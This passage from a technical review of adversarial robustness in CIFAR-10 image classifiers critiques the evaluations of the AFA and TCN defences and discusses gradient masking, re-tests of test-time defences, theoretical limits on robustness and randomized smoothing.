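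With PGD training and AFA, accuracy under the adaptive attack was 48.2%, 4.9 points higher than under 200 steps of plain PGD. The adaptive attack was also weaker against the other three AFA networks, by 3.2 to 5.1 points. It therefore fails the check that an adaptive attack should be at least as effective as the plain one.

The 2021 preprint suggests a reason. It reports the same four adaptive results as the 2024 journal version, but plain PGD gave 50.0% for PGD training with AFA. The adaptive attack was 1.8 points more effective than the plain one in the preprint, and Zhao and colleagues concluded from this small difference that the weight generator was fairly robust. For the journal version, they increased plain PGD to 200 steps and apparently kept the old adaptive results. A short adaptive attack that does worse than a long plain one provides little evidence about the weight generator's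 robustness.

The extra loss term may also have misdirected the attack. Tramèr and colleagues advise against adding unnecessary terms, and want a loss whose higher values always mean a more successful attack. Suppose one permitted change gives a classification loss of 2.5 and a loss on W0 of 0.1, and a second gives 0.4 and 3. At a ratio of 1:1, the attack picks the second change, because its total is 3.4 rather than 2.6. That change fails, because a classification loss of 0.4 means the correct class still has a probability of 67%. The first change would have succeeded, because a loss of 2.5 means a probability of 8%, which can't be the highest of ten.

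A simpler attack would use only the classification loss and pass its gradient through the whole network, including the weight generator, for several hundred steps from many starting points. The attacker could also prepare images against each BN branch separately and try them on the complete network, and could use Square Attack. As described, AFA has no random parts and runs no optimisation at test time, so AutoAttack should work on it without modification.

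No independent group appears to have published such a test of AFA. Both versions of the paper promise to release the code on acceptance.

### The case against gradient masking

Zhao and colleagues give two reasons to think that AFA's robustness doesn't come from gradient masking. PGD lowers its accuracy more than FGSM does, and attacks computed on AFA lower it more than attacks computed on another network. The opposite result in either comparison would make masking likely. But passing both checks doesn't rule out masking, because a defence can distort the gradient enough to weaken PGD without making it weaker than FGSM, which is a very crude attack.

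TCN passes the FGSM check but still does badly against AutoAttack. Hou and Liu's ResNet-18 version scores 54.74% under FGSM at 8/255 and, as expected, a lower 45.16% under PGD-20. Under AutoAttack, it scores only 25.28%.

AFA's FGSM result also needs an explanation. The network trained with PGD and AFA is 81.1% accurate under FGSM at 8/255, 25 points more than the one trained the same way without AFA. Under PGD, its accuracy was 83.9% at 2/255 and 72.6% at 4/255, so FGSM at 8/255 lowers its accuracy about as much as PGD would at 2.5/255. For the network without AFA, FGSM at 8/255 does about as much harm as PGD would at 6/255.

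This gap could come from AFA working as intended. On an unmodified image, the generator should favour the clean branch, so FGSM computes its one gradient for a network close to that branch. After the full step of 8/255, the generator would shift towards BN4, so the gradient would no longer match the network processing the image. PGD computes a new gradient at every step and can follow the shift. This is a guess, because nobody has reported how the blend moves during an FGSM attack. Even if it is right, the benefit is limited to attacks that take a single step.

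The comparison with attacks from another network is also weak evidence, because those attacks were much less effective than direct ones. Zhao and colleagues prepared them on one adversarially trained ResNet-50. At 8/255, the model trained with PGD and AFA kept 67.9% accuracy under these transfer attacks, compared with 43.3% under direct PGD. Even a model with partly masked gradients could easily resist attacks this weak. The preprint refers to Square Attack results in its supplementary material, but the journal's tables leave them out.

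Under transfer attacks, the accuracy of PGD training with AFA also changes oddly, rising from 90.5% at 2/255 to 91.9% at 4/255, then dropping by 24 points at 8/255. AFA's blend varies from image to image, but it is still a fixed classifier, so its true accuracy can't rise with the attack budget. The transfer attack may simply become less suitable at a particular size, but at least one of these figures must overstate the network's robustness.

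### TCN under AutoAttack

Hou and Liu report AutoAttack results for TCN in an appendix, apparently with the setting matched to each attack. The table compares them with ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10. "Five networks" means that each test budget uses the ordinary network trained at that budget. The last column averages the five accuracies.

| Network | Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Average |
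|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Fixed 4/255 | 88.51 | 80.64 | 74.22 | 56.07 | 26.78 | 65.24 |
| ResNet-18 | Fixed 8/255 | 84.07 | 74.32 | 68.10 | 56.97 | 31.29 | 62.95 |
| ResNet-18 | Five networks | 95.09 | 83.65 | 75.03 | 56.07 | 31.29 | 68.23 |
| ResNet-18 | TCN | 93.85 | 84.25 | 73.92 | 54.66 | 25.28 | 66.39 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Fixed 4/255 | 90.91 | 84.95 | 79.14 | 63.09 | 31.49 | 69.92 |
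| WideResNet-28-10 | Fixed 8/255 | 86.40 | 80.94 | 75.03 | 60.88 | 37.51 | 68.15 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Five networks | 95.37 | 85.66 | 77.53 | 63.09 | 37.51 | 71.83 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | TCN | 94.56 | 86.36 | 76.03 | 52.76 | 24.47 | 66.84 |

At 8/255, TCN is 6.01 points behind ordinary training with ResNet-18 and 13.04 points behind with the wide network, whereas under PGD-20 it was ahead by 2.06 and 1.54 points. These figures contradict the claim in the appendix text that TCN matches or surpasses the best ordinary network at every budget and under all three attacks. TCN leads both sets of ordinary networks only at 1/255, by 0.60 and 0.70 points.

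When given the correct attack strength each time, the smaller TCN still beats the best single ordinary ResNet-18 by 1.15 points on average, though it no longer beats the five separate networks. The wide TCN, even with the correct strength, averages 3.08 points less than one ordinary network trained at 4/255 and given no information about the attack.

TCN's advantage at a fixed setting also disappears at both ends of the range. When set to 8/255, the ResNet-18 version of TCN scores 87.44% on clean images and 25.28% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The ordinary ResNet-18 trained at 4/255 scores higher on both, with 88.51% and 26.78%. Hou and Liu don't report AutoAttack results for this setting at smaller budgets.

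At 8/255, the smaller TCN's accuracy is 19.88 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20, and the wide TCN's is 22.16 points lower. The corresponding drops for the ordinary networks trained at 8/255 are 11.81 and 7.58 points. PGD-20 misses many harmful changes to the image within the budget. TCN's choice of setting doesn't explain this, because an attacker can't influence it by changing the image. Gradient masking is one possible cause, but Hou and Liu don't discuss the gap.

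### The record of defences that adapt to the image

Croce and colleagues re-tested nine published defences that adjust the image, the features or the network at test time. Most of them solve a small optimisation problem for every image. The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 under attacks of 8/255, or 2/255 for the defence that corrects features. The last column shows how much longer it takes to classify an image with each defence.

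| What the defence does at test time | Original claim | Re-test | Same network without it | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes features through a layer designed to settle at stable points | 57.76 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
| Corrects features in several layers | 50 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 59× |
| Changes the image to raise the loss for all classes | 65.70 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |
| Changes the image to raise confidence in the predicted class | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
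| Changes the image until altered versions of it give similar answers | 51.02 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
| Changes the image to look clean to a discriminator used in training | 65.07 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4× |
| Changes the image to look clean to a separate discriminator | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
| Changes the image to restore the structure of natural images | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
| Adds noise, then removes it with a generative model | 69.71 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |

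Five of these defences start from a network that is already robust. None improved it, and four made it worse. The generative model gave a fragile network some real robustness, but the 33.7% it reached is well below what adversarial training achieves, and each image takes 176 times as long.

The defence that corrects features has a similar aim to AFA. It assumes that an attack disturbs a network's features more with each layer, so it adds a correction to each layer's output to return the features to their usual pattern. Its inventors argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible because an attacker would have to push the corrections to zero and compute gradients through the whole optimisation.

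Croce and colleagues needed to do neither. At each step, they ran the defence to compute its corrections, treated those corrections as constants, and took the gradient of the final pass. This technique, called BPDA, runs the real defence to get the answer but replaces a difficult part with something simpler when computing gradients. In their reproduction, accuracy fell from 34.5% under an attack prepared on the undefended network to 9.5% under the same 20 steps of PGD with this gradient, and to 5.6% under Auto-PGD. Although the gradient ignored how the corrections depended on the image, the approximation worked because the attacker recomputed them after every step.

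The test most like AFA's adaptive test was done on AID-purifier, the defence with a separate discriminator. The discriminator learns to tell clean images from attacked ones, and the defence changes each image to look cleaner before the network classifies it. Its inventors tried an adaptive attack that combined the classification loss with the discriminator's output, much as Zhao and colleagues combined that loss with a loss on W0. Like theirs, this attack was no more effective than the plain one.

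Croce and colleagues used Auto-PGD and BPDA to attack the complete system, a network defended by AID-purifier, through the classification loss. On CIFAR-10, the system's accuracy was 56.0% under attacks transferred from the network without the purifier. Direct attacks lowered it to 43.8%, below the 49.3% that the network scored alone. On CIFAR-100, the system scored 32.3% under transferred attacks and 18.2% under direct ones, compared with 23.3% for the network alone. AID-purifier therefore passes the transfer check that Zhao and colleagues used as evidence against masking, even though it makes the network less robust.

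AutoAttack can also make a defence look stronger than it is when a tester prepares images on one network and uses them on another. By default, it returns the original image if its attack fails. If the first network is robust, most of the returned images may be unmodified, and the second network gets many of them right. This affected the defence with the stable layer, which scored 60.9% on images that AutoAttack had prepared on the network without that layer. When Croce and colleagues used the most harmful change found for every image, even when the attack had failed, accuracy fell to 52.2%.

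AFA differs from most of these defences because it needs no optimisation for each image. Their failures don't prove that AFA will fail, and some of its measured gain could be real. But they make a gain of one or two points hard to accept until AFA has been tested with an effective adaptive attack. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) likewise concludes from Croce and colleagues' work that most such defences were less robust than reported and can't compete with networks that stay fixed at test time.

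Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training hadn't reliably found input changes that fooled the defended network. The same could happen to AFA if the attacks in stage II don't target the blended network.

### Beyond the training range

AFA was tested at only one strength missing from its training, 1/255, which lies between two it had trained on. Hou and Liu call strengths of 3, 5, 6 and 7/255 "unseen" for TCN, but these also lie inside its training range. Both groups therefore tested interpolation, which means resisting attacks at strengths between those used in training. A claim about arbitrary strengths also requires extrapolation, which means resisting attacks larger than any in training.

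Even TCN's interpolation results are uncertain. TCN beat the best ordinary ResNet-18 by 3.16 points at 6/255, but Hou and Liu used PGD-20 as their default attack and report no AutoAttack results for the unseen budgets. AutoAttack reversed TCN's lead at 8/255, so it may do the same at 5, 6 and 7/255.

AFA can adjust no further for attacks larger than 8/255 than it would for an attack of 8/255. Since W0 stays between 0 and 1, the blend can't go beyond BN4, the branch for 8/255. Extending the drift in features along a straight line to 16/255 would require a negative W0, which the generator can't produce.

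A user can enter 12/255 as TCN's setting, but the Fourier encoding may give the network a misleading code. With a frequency of 10, the sine part of the code drops from 0.92 at 8/255 to 0.18 at 12/255. Within the training range, a sine of 0.18 corresponds to a budget below 1/255. The cosine part is −0.98, lower than any value used in training. Other frequencies produce different combinations, which the network was not trained to interpret. Leaving the setting at 8/255 is safer.

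Each network's accuracy at 8/255 is also an upper limit on its accuracy against larger attacks. AFA with PGD training can't exceed 43.3% at 12/255 on the same test images, and TCN at its 8/255 setting can't exceed 25.28% with ResNet-18.

Hou and Liu's results for ordinary networks show how well plain adversarial training extrapolates to larger attacks, at least from small training budgets. The table shows how far a network's accuracy under AutoAttack falls below that of a network trained for those attacks when the attacks exceed the first network's training budget. Ranges cover the different training budgets.

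| Attack size compared with training budget | ResNet-18, points lost | WideResNet-28-10, points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as large | 3.7 to 4.5 | 3.9 to 6.0 |
| Four times as large | 13.3 to 15.0 | 17.6 to 18.9 |
| Eight times as large | 24.2 | 30.1 |

A network trained at half the necessary budget thus loses only a few points. A method said to handle unfamiliar strengths should do better, because plain training does this well without any special design. There are no published results for AFA or TCN at budgets above their training ranges.

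Some feature-alignment work does test larger attacks. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) covers a different method from AFA, despite the shared initials. The method trains against changes that maximise a feature-alignment loss, and the paper tests it with PGD attacks of increasing size and, separately, with an increasing number of steps. The paper acknowledges that larger changes to the image misalign the features and leaves this to future work. It also reports that accuracy improved with more attack steps. A longer attack that keeps its best result can't do worse than a shorter one from the same starting point, so higher accuracy with more steps would suggest that the attack needs fixing.

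*DeepDefense* (2025) trains networks to align features with gradients in either the first layer or the first three. It plots the accuracy of six CIFAR-10 networks as the attack budget grows, under attacks that include Square Attack and two forms of Auto-PGD.

The clearest gain against attacks larger than the training budget comes from Dai and colleagues' variation regularisation, which doesn't adapt to the image. Under AutoAttack, its gain of about five points at 12/255 held, though clean accuracy fell by more than that. The advantage of adversarial feature desensitization at budgets up to 32/255 nearly vanished under the same attack.

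## Is there an attack size that no classifier can resist?

No classifier can resist a large enough attack, because the attacker can turn pictures of different classes into the same picture. Testing a defence at 32/255 therefore makes sense only if some classifier could resist attacks of that size.

### Two images and their midpoint

If a picture of a cat and a picture of a truck differ by at most d in any pixel value, the image halfway between them differs from each by at most d/2. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to d/2 can therefore turn either picture into that midpoint. A classifier gives the midpoint only one label, so it must be wrong for at least one of the two pictures.

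Conditioning doesn't help, because TCN receives the same image and the same setting in both cases. AFA computes its blend from the image alone, so it can't distinguish the two cases either. A classifier that randomizes its answers can divide its errors between the two pictures, but its probabilities of classifying each one correctly still add up to at most 1.

At a budget of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, because every possible pixel value lies within 0.5 of the middle value. Ordinary image files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the budget has to be 128/255 to raise a 0 to a middle grey of 128. Robust accuracy then can't exceed the share of the largest class, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. A classifier that labels every image "cat" reaches this limit, and its accuracy stays at 10% at every budget.

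Published results sometimes claim robustness to attacks that no classifier can resist. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) discusses a defence that was said to hold attacks to a success rate of at most 30% at a budget of 2.0, twice the whole range of a pixel. An attacker with a budget of 1.0 could replace any picture with any other, so the attacks used to test the defence must have been ineffective. A better attack with a budget of 0.25 reduced the defence's accuracy to 0%.

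### How far apart are the classes?

Yang and colleagues measured class separation on four datasets and used it to argue that accuracy and robustness need not conflict. The table converts their L∞ distances to steps of 1/255. Restricted ImageNet contains images from some of ImageNet's classes.

| Dataset | Usual budget | Closest training images of different classes | Half that distance | Closest test and training images of different classes |
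|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25.5 | 188 | 94 | 207 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 54 | 27 | 56 |
| SVHN | 8 | 24 | 12 | 28 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.3 | 46 | 23 | 57 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three training images, including two copies of one picture with different labels. d is zero for such a pair, so every classifier gets one of them wrong even without an attack.

On CIFAR-10, the midpoint argument shows that any classifier must fail on at least one image once the attack size reaches about 27/255. At that size, the argument applies only to the closest pair of measured images. Between 8/255 and 27/255, it doesn't rule out a classifier that resists attacks on all the measured images. A larger set of images could contain a closer pair, which would lower the limit, but Yang and colleagues reply that such pairs must be rare, since the test sets don't contain them.

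The distances are also a poor guide to what training can achieve. In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022), the best training budget on CIFAR-10 was less than a fifth of the value that class separation suggested, though the paper tested random corruption rather than attacks.

To find out how quickly the limit tightens beyond the closest pair, researchers have to consider all the conflicts together. Bhagoji (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, did this for two classes, and Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, extended it to more. They link two images of different classes whenever the attacker can turn both into the same picture. If qᵢ is the classifier's chance of being right about image i under attack, every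 link requires

qᵢ + qⱼ ≤ 1.

If an attack can turn two or more images of different classes into the same picture, their chances q of being classified correctly under attack can't add up to more than 1. The highest average q that meets this condition for every such group is the best robust accuracy any classifier could have on those images. For three equally likely images, this is 50% if any two can become the same picture but all three can't, and 33% if all three can.

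Attack size here is measured with the L2 norm, so the budgets don't convert directly to steps of 1/255. On CIFAR-10's training images, the highest accuracy any classifier could reach was still 100% at an L2 budget of 2.0, four times the standard one. The best network with a proven guarantee was 20% accurate at that budget. In a smaller test with only planes, birds and ships, a wide network trained with TRADES misclassified nearly 60% of its training images under attack, although the lowest possible error at that test's budget was close to zero. Overlap between the classes therefore can't explain why current networks fail at these budgets.

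### Changes that alter what people see

These limits assume that the original label stays correct however much the image changes, but a person may stop agreeing with it at a much smaller attack size. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) define ε*(x) as the size of the smallest change that makes people give image x a different label. A network trained against attacks smaller than ε*(x) may still react to larger changes that don't matter to people, while one trained against larger attacks learns to ignore changes that do matter, a failure they call excessive invariance.

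Experiments on MNIST demonstrated this. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched for the closest training image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and moved the test digit towards it within the budget. People then labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. At a budget of 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% of the images, and people editing the images by hand succeeded on 26%. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

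On MNIST, half the smallest distance between images of different classes is 0.37, so the midpoint argument doesn't rule out a classifier that resists every attack of size 0.3. Attacks smaller than 0.37 can still change the label a person would give, because an altered 3 only has to look like a 5, not match one in the dataset.

One network has a proven accuracy of 87% at 0.4, which means that for 87% of pictures it is guaranteed to keep the original, correct answer under every permitted change. On the pictures edited by hand at that budget, it agreed with people only 12% of the time, about as often as guessing among ten digits. The network is therefore very robust by the usual measure, even though it mislabels most of the hand-edited pictures.

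Replacing the L∞ norm with a distance that matches human judgement would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is as hard as classifying the images. A program that had one could label any picture perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example. Their experiments cover only MNIST, because it was the only dataset on which networks resisted large attacks. They expect the same conflict on harder images once networks become robust enough for it to appear.

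### Training at 16/255 with labels that follow perception

*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) groups attack budgets on CIFAR-10 by their visible effect. The researchers consider changes of 8/255 imperceptible. Attacks at 32/255 often change what people see, so the researchers consider robustness there practically irrelevant. At 16/255, some attacked images look unchanged, while others look partly like another class. One attacked frog resembles a deer, but ordinary adversarial training would still label it a frog. This conflict between label and appearance helps explain why raising the budget of plain PGD training from 8/255 to 16/255 cut their network's clean accuracy from 81.12% to 64.93%.

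Their method, Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training (OA-AT), trains in the ordinary way until the budget reaches 12/255. It then alternates between two kinds of attack:

- One attack raises the loss while keeping the picture visually similar to the original. It measures similarity with LPIPS, a distance computed from a network's features that agrees well with human judgements. Training asks for the same prediction as on the clean image.
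- The other is an ordinary PGD attack, which may change what people see. Training asks for a blend of the network's predictions on the clean image and on a more heavily attacked version.

Suppose the network gives "frog" a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.3 on the heavily attacked one. If the clean prediction has a weight of 0.8, the target probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. The network may then give "frog" a lower probability as the picture starts to resemble a deer. No person labels the attacked images, so the method uses the network's own predictions as a substitute for human perception.

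The table compares OA-AT with AWP, a version of TRADES that also disturbs the network's weights during training. The accuracies under attack come from AutoAttack.

| Network | Method | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | AWP | 80.47 | 49.87 | 19.23 |
| ResNet-18 | OA-AT | 80.24 | 50.88 | 22.05 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | AWP | 85.36 | 56.17 | 23.11 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | OA-AT | 85.32 | 58.04 | 26.57 |

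OA-AT gains about three points at 16/255 with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Removing both the blended targets and the LPIPS term from the ResNet-18 version lowered clean accuracy by 3.08 points but raised accuracy under a gradient attack at 16/255 by 2.20 points. Training the model to follow human perception therefore lowers its measured robustness somewhat. This may be the right choice when the attacked frog really looks like a deer, but the test still counts "deer" as an error.

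Addepalli and colleagues also found that high-contrast images keep their appearance under large attack budgets, while low-contrast ones change class sooner. They put the limit for imperceptible changes at 4/255 on SVHN, half the limit for CIFAR-10.

### People and networks at 8/255

Even an attack of size 8/255 can change what people see in an image. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a very large CIFAR-10 network that reached 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack, the latter a record at the time. They then showed three people the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the network.

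Assuming those people would have labelled all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the full test set was 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid because the original label no longer fitted. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49% and the people's to 96.46%.

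Addepalli and colleagues therefore oversimplify when they call attacks of size 8/255 imperceptible. Attacks on a robust network have to change features that people also use, so they are more likely than attacks on an ordinary network to change the class a person sees in the image.

The study was small, and all three raters belonged to the research team. They also misclassified some of the originals, so the attack didn't cause all of the 9.5-point shortfall. The attack was designed to fool the network, though, and one designed to fool people might lower human accuracy further.

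The same team estimated how far robustness can improve by making networks and datasets larger. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images and fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from these two sizes. For perfect generated images it has the form

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. Converted to accuracy at 8/255, this remaining loss corresponds to a ceiling of about 90%.

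The ceiling is close to human accuracy, which Bartoldson and colleagues take as evidence that invalid images cause the ceiling. But the ceiling is a long extrapolation from networks that were at most 74% accurate. They estimate that reaching human performance with present methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) also argues that some successful attacks at 8/255 really change what a picture shows. The paper defends a disputed method and describes its measurements as preliminary, so it adds little to the human study.

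### A guaranteed radius for each image

Since images tolerate different amounts of change, a classifier could state how large an attack it can resist on each one. Randomized smoothing does this with a single network. It adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies the result, repeats this thousands of times and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a probability p above one half, no change with an L2 norm below

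R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter it. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, a picture for which 90% of the noisy copies get the same label has a radius of 0.64, and one with 99% agreement has a radius of 1.16. The guarantee holds against every attack method, but it is statistical, because the classifier has to estimate p from a sample. Researchers commonly allow a 0.1% chance of error.

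*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) points out that the sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies get the same label, p could be slightly below 1. At the usual confidence, this limits the radius to about 3.2σ, and more copies raise that limit only slowly. Certifying large changes therefore takes more noise, which makes the pictures harder to classify. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020), raising σ from 0.12 to 3.00 increased the average radius of correctly classified images from 0.34 to 1.80 but lowered accuracy.

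*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) varies the noise between images. A second network sets the noise level σ for each image to 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0. This network resembles AFA's weight generator and has the same potential weakness, because an attacker might change its output. The method therefore smooths the second network too, which gives the choice of σ its own guaranteed radius. The final radius is the smaller of the radii for σ and the label, so if the choice of σ is safe up to 0.6 and the label up to 0.9, the image gets a radius of 0.6.

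The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, the percentage of images with the correct label and at least the stated L2 radius.

| Noise level | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 86.61 | 57.02 | 35.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| σ = 0.5 | 73.49 | 49.46 | 38.20 | 19.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| σ = 1.0 | 47.98 | 32.17 | 25.16 | 14.49 | 4.89 | 2.15 |
| Chosen for each image | 70.53 | 45.27 | 34.15 | 17.84 | 6.65 | 3.14 |

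Fixed noise levels (σ) follow the same pattern as fixed budgets in adversarial training, with low noise best for small radii and high noise best for large ones. Choosing the noise for each image gives one classifier that covers the whole range and beats a fixed σ of 1.0 at every radius. But up to a radius of 1.25, it is 1.7 to 4.2 points behind a fixed σ of 0.5, even though Sun and colleagues fine-tuned its classifier and not the fixed-noise one. On ImageNet, it trails a fixed σ of 0.5 at every reported radius up to 1.5.

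Other recent smoothing methods still face this trade-off. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes a method that has the best certified accuracy at a radius of 1.00 but is 3.1 points behind the best method at 0.75.

The guarantees are much weaker for L∞ attacks. An L∞ attack of size 8/255 can change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, which gives an L2 norm of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. Sun and colleagues' method certifies 8.83% of images at an L2 radius of 1.75, so this is roughly the accuracy it can guarantee against every L∞ attack of size 8/255. Adversarially trained networks have far higher accuracy under AutoAttack, but that accuracy isn't guaranteed against every attack.

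### What "arbitrary size" can mean

No classifier can keep a useful accuracy at every attack size. On CIFAR-10, an attack of size 128/255 can turn every image into the same plain grey one. The classifier must then give every image the same label, which limits its accuracy to 10% because the ten classes are equally common. Much smaller attacks can already change what some pictures show, so a classifier that keeps the original label will be wrong about those pictures.

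A more modest version of the question is whether one network can resist attacks of any budget within a stated range without retraining. None of these limits rules this out on CIFAR-10 for budgets up to 8/255, the largest in the AFA and TCN tests, as long as perfect accuracy isn't required. A classifier can also avoid using one budget for all images by giving each image its own radius, as smoothing does.

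The limits also don't explain why present networks make so many errors at 8/255. People misclassified about a tenth of the attacked images in Bartoldson and colleagues' study, while AFA with PGD training misclassifies more than half and TCN about three quarters.
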